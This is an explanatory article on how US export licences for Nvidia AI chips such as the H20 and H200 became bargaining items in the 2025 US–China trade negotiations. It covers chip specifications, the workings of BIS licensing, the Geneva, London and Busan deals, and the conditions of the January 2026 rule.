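# AI chip exports as bargaining chips in the US–China trade negotiations of 2025

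## Chips, export licences and the trade war of 2025

American sales of artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China became a subject of bargaining in the two countries' 2025 trade war. These processors are built for the arithmetic behind AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the US government had kept the most powerful chips out of China on national security grounds. In April 2025 President Donald Trump's administration also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for Chinese customers. By August it had let those sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce at Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and over the following months the administration opened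 the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

Supporters and critics of these sales disagree about what the United States got in return and how much the chips help China. Some also ask whether Washington could have made the sales conditional on commitments that reduce the risks of AI.

### What the chips do

Developers use AI chips to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them as the model processes huge quantities of data. Running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Large developers do both on thousands of chips wired together in data centres. The computing power they can get, or compute, limits how large a model they can train and how many people they can serve.

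According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, processing power usually sets the limit in training, while memory bandwidth usually sets it in inference. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from the memory beside it. A model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, and a fast processor doesn't help if it has to wait for them.

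US export rules measure processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This puts chips that do many low-precision operations on the same scale as chips that do fewer high-precision ones. For example, *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 148 trillion 16-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 2,368.

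| Chip | Generation | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 2,368 | 4.0 | Announced November 2023 |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,840 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 60,000 | 8.0 | 2025 |

The H200's figures come from a news explainer, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* lists the B300, the flagship of the Blackwell generation, at 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Multiplying that rate by four bits gives the chip's TPP.

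The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's total processing performance (TPP) but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so it is a poor choice for training a large model and a good one for running it. Judging the chip by TPP alone therefore underrates it. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, written shortly before the H20 went into mass production, put it more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at running language models, although Washington had banned the H100 and not the H20.

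TPP misleads in the other direction for the H200 and Blackwell, overstating the gap between them. By that measure the B300 is almost four times as powerful as the H200, but it reaches that figure with 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot do natively. Khan and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that was yet using 4-bit arithmetic to train large models in December 2025. In 8-bit arithmetic the B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H200. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, and Khan and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could build a training cluster from H200s as powerful as an American one for around 50 per cent more money. They also count 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters as running mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. Their report leans against large sales, and the cost estimate will worsen for the H200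 as developers move to 4-bit arithmetic, but companies were still training leading models on the H200 in 2025.

Nvidia also designed a Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, with half the B300's specifications. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* rates it as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. Trump decided in late 2025 not to allow exports of the B30A.

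### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a product to a buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also chairs the process through which the Department of Defense and other agencies review these licences. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

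BIS keeps a list of controlled products, the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of product a number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips are listed as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. BIS then sets which destinations require a licence. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China has to apply for one, and BIS and its partner agencies judge the application against a published review policy.

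The licence review policy often matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a special reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. The legal difference is one of degree, since BIS clarified in 2023 that a presumption of denial still allows individual approvals. For business, it is close to the difference between a closed market and an open one, because a company is unlikely to book factory capacity for sales that officials expect to refuse. In January 2026, BIS kept the H200 on the control list but changed its review policy from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

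Officials can also attach conditions to a licence. GAO, Congress's auditor, has noted the value of consulting the reviewing agencies before BIS changes or removes these conditions.

BIS can do all this quickly. The 2018 act exempts its rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for public comment, and BIS used this exemption for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). It can also tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen chip sales within days, without a vote in Congress. Congress gave the executive this speed for security reasons, but it also lets an administration easily offer looser chip controls, or threaten tighter ones, in a negotiation.

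### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The rules that shut China out of the market for top AI chips date from 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified them on the grounds that the Chinese state was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve the design and testing of nuclear and other weapons, and monitor its citizens. BIS also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, which makes it hard for an exporter to know where a product will end up. BIS set a presumption of denial for most licence applications.

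The 2022 BIS rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that BIS combined the two limits on the theory that AI capability came from strong chips joined in large numbers. Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either one. In place of the controlled A100 and H100, it produced the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second while leaving the processing power nearly unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

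In October 2023 BIS closed this route. It dropped interconnect speed as a test, kept the limit on processing power and added a limit on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Without it, a company could sell several small, dense chips in place of one large one. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and several other chips. The controls were due to start in November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. China had once supplied as much as a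 quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. By early 2024, according to Fortune (2024), it supplied a mid-single-digit percentage.

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 BIS rule. Its engineers started from the H100 and reduced the number of working processor cores until the chip fell under the rule's limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. They kept the fast memory because the rule did not limit memory bandwidth. As a result, the H20 is weak at training but strong at inference.

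Washington knew that Nvidia would go on selling chips below the export limit and did not object in principle. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Joe Biden, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" below the limit (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The aim was to restrict only the most advanced chips, a policy that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called a "small yard" with a "high fence".

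The controls were imposed for security rather than trade. In the 2023 announcement Raimondo spoke of military applications and mentioned trade only as something to protect, promising to act while "minimizing any unintended impact on trade flows". The controls were also meant to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress, but that is a reason to keep them whatever China offers for their removal. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials saw the 2025 negotiations as a break with the earlier American practice of refusing to bargain over export controls. CSIS's *Export Controls* likewise lists their use as bargaining chips in trade talks among the later purposes that had little to do with security.

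### The weapons of the trade war

Tariffs were the most visible weapon of 2025. In April the United States and China raised them in steps until each taxed most of the other's goods at more than 100 per cent. Tariffs that high stop much of the trade they tax, but they work slowly and hurt the country that imposes them, because its own importers pay the tax.

Export licensing works faster if the other side has no second supplier. China has this advantage in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use several of them in strong permanent magnets, which go into electric motors, drones, missiles and many ordinary machines. In April 2025 Beijing began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them. A magnet may cost only a few dollars, but carmakers cannot finish a car without it, and within weeks some were warning of stoppages.

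China's hold on rare earths comes from the stages after mining, above all refining, where it accounts for around nine-tenths of world output by most estimates. The metals are not especially scarce, and the United States mines them in California. But they occur mixed together in the ore and are chemically so similar that refiners have to pass them through hundreds of successive solvent baths to separate them, which leaves toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. A competitor needs permits, a refinery and engineers who know how to run it, then further plants to turn the refined oxides into metal and the metal into magnets, which customers must test before they rely on them. It also needs investors willing to bet that China will not increase supply and push the price below the new plant's costs. Even with government money, all this takes years, far longer than the months a trade negotiation lasts.

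Washington could also restrict supplies that China relied on, including chips and electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. American companies are strong in this field. In May 2025 BIS told makers of the software that they needed licences to sell to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The same briefing cites press reports that BIS held back other export-control actions against China during the tariff talks. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the British think tank BISI, argues that the mineral restrictions also pushed the United States to soften its position on AI chips.

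### Linkage, security conditions and safety conditions

The exchange of design software for magnets is an example of linkage, in which a concession on one issue depends on conduct on another. Linkage was already part of the debate about AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) distinguished three goals of chip export policy: controlling the technology, promoting the country's own products, and gaining leverage. Under a strategy of leverage, Washington might offer chips in return for lower tariffs, higher military spending or the sale of investments in China. The paper applied this strategy to countries other than China, in particular the Gulf states and India, and assumed that China would remain under strict controls. Within three months the administration was bargaining over chips with China too.

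A government can also attach conditions to the sale itself, which bind the exporter and the customer rather than the other government. Security conditions restrict who may receive or use a chip, and where. Among other such conditions, the January 2026 rule requires exporters to confirm that the chips are not for a military user and that no military user will get remote access, which means using the chips over a network without importing them.

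A safety condition governs how AI is developed or used. For example, it might require a Chinese developer to test any model it trains on the chips for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to report the result before releasing the model. None of the nine certifications in the January 2026 rule is of this kind. One requires an independent laboratory to test the chip, to confirm that it is no faster than the exporter has declared. Another restricts who may hold a model, by forbidding cloud providers to pass on the weights (the trained parameters) of models built on the chips to users whom the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. A disclosed civilian customer could train a dangerous model on H200s and publish it untested without breaking any of the nine certifications, provided the weights did not reach users whom the rule excludes.

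## The H20 ban and its reversal, April to August 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China, and in July it promised to let sales resume. In between, American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva and London. Administration officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the promise was part of the agreements reached there.

### The April licence requirement

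On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials justified this on security grounds, saying that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. It was unclear whether the government would grant any licences, Reuters reported on 15 April in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, carried by Fidelity. In practice the requirement worked as a ban, and Nvidia's shipments to China stopped.

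Security concerns about the H20 predated the April tariffs. In January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned the administration that the chip could help China develop advanced AI. Reuters also quoted a group that claimed Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model. The group thought this very likely broke existing American rules on supercomputers, and that DeepSeek had probably broken them too. But one of Trump's orders raising tariffs on Chinese goods was also dated 9 April, so the timing fits a bargaining motive as well as a security one.

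Nvidia now held stock that it could not easily sell outside China, and it had committed to buying more parts. In its April filing the company forecast $5.5 billion in charges. Nvidia (2025) reported on 28 May that the charge was $4.5 billion, which cut its gross margin for the quarter from 71.3 to 61.0 per cent. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. On these figures the ban would cost Nvidia some $10.5 billion in sales by the end of July, which helps explain why its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied so hard against it.

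### Geneva and the weeks after it

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in Geneva in May for the first round of talks. They agreed on a one-page statement, which the White House published as *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) and the Chinese government published through Xinhua as *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025).

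In it, each government cancelled the tariff increases it had added during the escalation of early April. That left the first increase of 34 percentage points on each side, of which they suspended 24 for 90 days and kept 10. China also promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

The United States made no matching promise about its own non-tariff measures, and the text does not mention chips, American export controls or rare earths. The Chinese promise still appears to cover rare earths, because Beijing had introduced its licensing rule for them on 4 April. Beijing kept that rule, and the promise left open whether "suspending" it meant scrapping it, approving applications quickly, or approving just enough of them to keep the other side's factories running.

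Each government soon accused the other of breaking the truce. By the end of May the talks had stalled, and Bessent said the two presidents would have to become involved, as Fortune (2025) reported. Washington meanwhile added restrictions. BIS sent its letters to the makers of chip-design software with little warning or detail, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025), published by an Australian think tank. American companies had about 80 per cent of the Chinese market for this software, according to ICAS (2025), a Washington institute that studies US–China relations. The administration also restricted sales of some jet engine parts, refused licences for several cargoes of ethane, which Chinese plants turn into plastics, and announced that it would revoke some Chinese students' visas.

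Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June. Around that time, before the next round of formal talks, Beijing issued temporary rare-earth licences to suppliers of three American carmakers, and some Chinese customers regained access to the design software.

### The London framework

Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. This time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined Bessent and Greer, according to PBS (2025). Lutnick's department includes BIS, so the talks now included the official responsible for export controls. Late on the second day the two sides announced a "framework" for restoring the Geneva truce.

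Trump wrote on social media the next morning that the deal was "done, subject to final approval" by himself and Xi. NewsNation's *Bessent testifies as US, China reach trade deal framework* reported the main terms he listed, which were that China would supply magnets and rare earths, the United States would charge 55 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and Chinese students could attend American universities. ICAS described a more limited exchange, in which China would ease limits on rare-earth exports for six months, and only for American companies outside the defence sector. Washington would lift its restrictions on jet engines and design software once the rare earths began to flow.

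The two governments signed an agreement in late June but did not publish it. Lutnick confirmed that it set out terms from the earlier talks, and Fortune (2025) noted that it still depended on what each side did next, including Chinese exports of rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry said only that it was speeding up its reviews and had approved "a certain number of compliant applications". Another Fortune (2025) report explained that Beijing had kept its controls and could tighten or loosen approvals as it liked. On 3 July, reports emerged that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the restrictions on design software.

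### The July assurance

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted" for the H20. AMD received a similar assurance for its own China chip, according to a Bloomberg article on TechCentral. The administration kept the licence requirement and promised to approve applications, whereas it had withdrawn the requirement for design software. It could therefore stop approving chip licences at any time without writing a new rule. China's concession on rare earths took the same form.

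Huang had met Trump at the White House days before the announcement. Huang was in Beijing when the news broke, talking to Chinese officials and telling reporters that American companies had to be able to compete in China.

### What officials said in June and in July

During the London talks, most officials suggested that AI chips were outside the bargain. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said around that time that high-end chips were not on the table. On 11 June Lutnick said that the United States would remove its countermeasures but would not give China its best chips, according to notes of his remarks in investingLive's *US Lutnick* (2025). The exception was a senior official who said on 9 June that the United States was willing to lift its controls on "certain chips" if China approved rare earth exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip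 Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025).

Bessent gave the firmest denial on 11 June, when Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked him at a subcommittee hearing about a news report of such an arrangement. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," Bessent replied. Van Hollen then asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips. Bessent said it had "done just the opposite", citing the H20 control. He called the H20 "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip".

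A day later Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, asked whether he had approved any export controls to strengthen the administration's position in the trade talks. Kessler said he had not, and that BIS imposed controls after "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests".

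On 15 July, less than five weeks after his denial, Bessent was asked by Bloomberg why the administration had changed its mind about the H20. He called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked whether this had been a quid pro quo, he said it "was all part of a mosaic", in which each country had things the other wanted. Lutnick was more specific, telling CNBC the same day that the administration had held up the chips and then promised the Chinese, as part of "the magnets deal", that sales would resume, according to Wccftech's transcript. He told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," as PC Gamer reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also called the decision "part of the overall trade negotiation".

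Their descriptions of the chip changed as well. In June it was "very upper-end". In July Bessent said that Huawei and other Chinese companies already made an equivalent, Sacks called it "heavily deprecated", and Lutnick ranked it as Nvidia's "fourth-best", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). These July remarks contain two reasons for allowing the sales that are in tension. If Chinese companies could already buy an equivalent chip at home, selling them the H20 would do little harm, but Beijing would also have had little reason to trade magnets for it.

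### Was there an exchange?

Bessent's two statements are hard to reconcile. Their timing doesn't explain the conflict, because he placed the bargaining in Geneva and London, and both meetings were over when he testified. He may have been denying only a one-for-one swap, with "mosaic" meaning that the H20 was one item among many. That reading fits Bessent's words, but Lutnick tied the chip specifically to the magnets. It also doesn't explain why Bessent cited the H20 control to a Senate subcommittee as proof of toughness if he had already used it as a bargaining chip.

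The July statements may instead have disguised a decision that Trump made for Nvidia's benefit. The New York Times reported that he had decided to allow the sales by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cited this report in a letter to Lutnick on 27 July, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), and argued that Trump could not have consulted the departments that review export licences. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the administration of "appeasing" Huang, who had attended a million-dollar-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club in April.

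But lobbying cannot fully explain the reversal, because the senior official's remark about "certain chips" came on 9 June, about a month before that meeting. Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributed the reversal to Trump's taste for deals, Nvidia's persuasion and the pressure China could exert through rare-earth licences and antitrust investigations. This explanation seems the most likely. Chips probably came up in the talks, the American side probably left open what it would do about them, and Huang's visit probably settled the matter. No public evidence shows a firm commitment on the H20 before July.

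Kessler's testimony also raises the question of why the administration imposed the control. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that the July statements contradicted his testimony. In their view, either the H20 was dangerous and the administration was now letting China buy it, or it was not dangerous and the administration had hurt an American company to gain leverage over tariffs.

The officials' statements do not fully contradict each other. Lutnick said that the administration held up the chips and then offered them back, which gives the order of events but not the motive. BIS could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April, as Kessler testified, and other officials could have decided in June that magnets mattered more. In that case, Kessler told the truth and the administration traded away a security control. Bessent's phrase "a negotiating chip" fits both this account and one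 in which the restriction was meant as leverage from the start.

### The reported freeze on new controls

Washington reportedly held back on more than the H20. In late July, just before a third round of talks in Stockholm, the Financial Times reported that the administration had been telling BIS for months to avoid tough moves on China. According to a summary in Tom's Hardware, *Trump eases China export restrictions to aid trade talks*, the aim was to protect the talks and help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. *Trump Trade* (de Sa-Mota, 2025) summarised the same report as describing a freeze on technology export curbs. The White House had not commented when Tom's Hardware published its article. The article also mentioned a letter from more than 20 former officials asking the administration to keep the H20 ban.

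Some of BIS's other actions do not fit a complete freeze lasting months. It had restricted chip-design software only two months earlier, at the end of May. The Strategist also reported that Kessler had threatened to withdraw the waivers that let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC send American chipmaking technology to their factories in China. The instruction may have come after the software letters, or it may have been a general preference that allowed exceptions, especially for measures useful as leverage. The Congressional Research Service refers to other press reports of delayed actions, which make some restraint likely but do not show how far it went.

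Nobody has claimed that Washington promised Beijing this restraint. If the report is right, the administration held back without being asked, to keep the talks going, and China did not have to give anything specific in return.

### Which concessions are in writing

Bessent, Greer and He met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July. Their governments issued a joint statement on 11 August (White House, *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm*, 2025; date from American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations*, 2025). They extended the suspension of the 24 points for another 90 days, and China repeated its promise about non-tariff countermeasures. The statement includes only the dates of the London meeting, but the Chinese readout of the Stockholm talks, translated by Geopolitechs, referred to carrying out "the London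 framework".

The table sets out the main concessions and the public evidence for each.

| Concession | Made by | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling or suspending most of the April tariffs | Both | Joint statements from Geneva and Stockholm |
| Suspending non-tariff countermeasures | China | The same statements, which do not name rare earths |
| Faster approval of rare-earth and magnet exports | China | Trump's post, American officials' remarks and a general confirmation by China's Commerce Ministry |
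| Lifting the curbs on chip-design software | United States | Press reports of notices to the companies |
| Admitting Chinese students | United States | Trump's post |
| Granting H20 licences | United States | Nvidia's announcement; interviews with Bessent, Lutnick and Sacks |
| Holding back new export controls | United States | The Financial Times report |

The tariff terms specify exact percentages and an expiry date. There is good evidence that the administration agreed to grant H20 licences, since Nvidia announced it and Bessent confirmed it. The interviews are the only evidence linking that decision to China's magnets, and they don't specify how many chips Washington would license, for how long, or what it would do if magnet deliveries slowed. On the day of the interviews, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson did not describe the licences as part of a bargain, and criticised the United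 States in general terms for "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing tech and trade issues".

Governments sometimes leave sensitive exchanges out of joint statements. If the Geneva joint statement had included the H20, the administration would have had to defend trading security controls in May, when Congress could have objected before the exchange happened. Instead, members of Congress learned of it from television two months later. Moolenaar, who had supported the April ban, said he would ask the Commerce Department for clarification.

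### August: licences but no shipments

The assurance did not lead to sales that summer. The US government began reviewing applications in late July and granted licences for some Chinese customers over the next few weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Officials had said they expected the US government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue but had not published a rule to that effect, and Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

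Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a single customer outside China, and China's share of its data-centre revenue dropped to a low single-digit percentage. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, left H20 sales to China out of the forecast for the next quarter. She said Nvidia could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth if the "geopolitical issues" eased.

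## The Busan truce and the H200, October 2025 to December 2026

The tariff truce that the United States and China had extended in August 2025 was due to end in November. Before then, each introduced an export control that reached companies in third countries, and Trump and Xi agreed at Busan on 30 October to suspend both controls. Neither government mentioned AI chips in its account of the Busan terms, but in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

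### The controls of September and October 2025

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that it regards as security risks. Exporters need a licence to supply them, which BIS generally refuses. The restrictions used to cover only the organisations named on the list, so a listed company could buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September BIS extended them to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones (*Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). Under this "Affiliates Rule", exporters had to trace who owned their customers, and to make further checks if a listed company held a significant minority stake.

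Ten days later China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced a much wider set of controls on rare earths. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required companies outside China to get the ministry's permission to export certain magnets, and parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value. A Japanese company selling a German customer a $1,000 component containing a dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium would have needed a Chinese permit. The United States already controlled some foreign-made goods in a similar way because they contained American parts or technology.

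MOFCOM also adopted the 50 per cent ownership test. It said it would normally refuse exports to military users, to companies on its control lists and to those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. It would review case by case any application connected with advanced chip production or with research on AI that had potential military uses. Beijing was therefore claiming a say over the supply chain behind the chips that Washington was keeping from China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) lists further measures from the same day, including controls on rare-earth processing technology and some lithium batteries, and the addition of 14 foreign organisations to a Chinese blacklist.

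The controls on goods made abroad were due to start on 1 December. Beijing suspended them before then, so they affected the negotiations through the threat of shortages.

### The Busan terms

Negotiators worked out most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and the two presidents met in Busan a few days later. The White House then published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and a spokesperson for China's MOFCOM issued a statement. The two accounts agree on the tariffs and on the suspension of the two new controls, but differ on much of the rest.

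| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| US tariff linked to fentanyl | Cut by 10 percentage points from 10 November 2025 | Same cut |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs | Higher rates suspended until 10 November 2026, 10 per cent rate kept | 24 points suspended for another year |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended for one year | Suspended for one year |
| China's controls of 9 October | Suspended, no period given | Suspended for one year |
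| China's earlier mineral controls | General licences for American users, described as a "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | China will end them | Only a reference to "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" |
| Soybeans | At least 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028 | Expanded farm trade, no amounts |
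| AI chips | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The White House said that China would end its retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers and allow the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a chipmaker, to export older kinds of chip. China's promise to end investigations, as worded, would cover the antitrust case it opened against Nvidia in 2024, but the fact sheet doesn't name the company. Washington made no commitment in either account to license a particular AI chip or to refrain from new controls on them.

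The two governments openly traded one American export control, the Affiliates Rule. MOFCOM listed the suspension of the rule and the suspension of its own October controls as a single item. The H20 licences had no such written link to China's magnets. BIS then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 in a notice published in the Federal Register (2025). The rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. According to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025), Beijing expected to keep discussing what would happen when the suspension ended.

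Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed chips, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). He said that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that this would include "a lot of the chips" but not Blackwell. He had praised Blackwell the day before, which had led to speculation that he would offer it to Xi. *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, added that the US trade representative expected Nvidia to find out from China what was possible. On these accounts, Beijing next had to decide what its companies could buy, since it had been discouraging them from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington already allowed.

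### The December announcement

On 8 December 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Fortune (2025) noted that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained off limits. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that other American chipmakers would also be eligible. In *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that opposed the decision, described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20, though the ratio is 6.7 by total processing performance (TPP).

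Trump wrote that he had informed Xi of the decision, that it came with conditions to protect national security, and that Xi had "responded positively!", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025). He mentioned nothing that China would do in exchange. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the announcement followed weeks of discussion with his advisers. In the public record, Washington made the decision and then informed Beijing. The presidents discussed Nvidia at Busan, so they may have reached an unwritten understanding there. But the evidence for an exchange is weaker than it was for the H20, which Lutnick had said on television was part of the magnets deal.

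The decision also came just after the Justice Department arrested two businessmen over a smuggling ring that had allegedly shipped H200s and other chips to China. The US attorney in the case had called the H200 "the building blocks of AI superiority", and FDD quoted the phrase in arguing against the new policy.

### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

Trump's post did not change the law, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had to replace the presumption of denial. It announced the change on 13 January 2026 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and the rule took effect two days later. The rule allows case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies the certifications it requires; otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

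| Condition | What the exporter has to show | Evidence BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power | TPP below 21,000 | Declared specifications, confirmed by a US laboratory |
| Memory bandwidth | Below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Declared specifications, confirmed by a US laboratory |
| Volume | Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50 per cent of US shipments of the same product | The exporter's shipment figures |
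| American supply | No delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity from US customers | The exporter's certification and supporting data |
| End use | No military or military-intelligence use, no use in weapons of mass destruction, no blacklisted party | The exporter's confirmation |
| Customer screening | Procedures to stop barred users from reaching the chips over a network | A description from the buyer, and a list of remote users connected with China and seven other places |
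| Site security | Physical protection of the chips | The exporter's description |

The H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well under the limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. BIS also gave AMD's MI325X as an example of a qualifying chip. The B300 exceeds both limits. The B30A, with a TPP of about 30,000 and bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, would fail on processing power alone. The 2023 rule had no bandwidth limit.

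**Volume cap.** The cap counts all shipments from a product's first sale in the United States to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS expressed the cap in units in its introduction to the rule and in total TPP in the legal text, but for a single model the two give the same ratio. A product with no American sales would have a cap of zero, which rules out another chip made only for China, like the A800 or H800.

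The end-use and screening conditions depend heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. A Chinese cloud company describes its screening procedures and names its remote customers, and Nvidia passes this on to BIS. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". It did not require inspections of the Chinese data centres or location verification, a technical check that a chip is still where the exporter was licensed to send it. If a buyer secretly gave a military laboratory access, BIS would probably have to learn of it from intelligence or an informant.

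The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, test them there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. BIS said in its press release that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the legal text requires only confirmation of technical specifications: processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory does not examine the buyer or how the buyer will use the chips.

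These conditions all concern security or protect American customers, and none is a safety condition. The closest to one is the ban on exports for use in chemical or biological weapons, which applies only to buyers who want the chips for that purpose.

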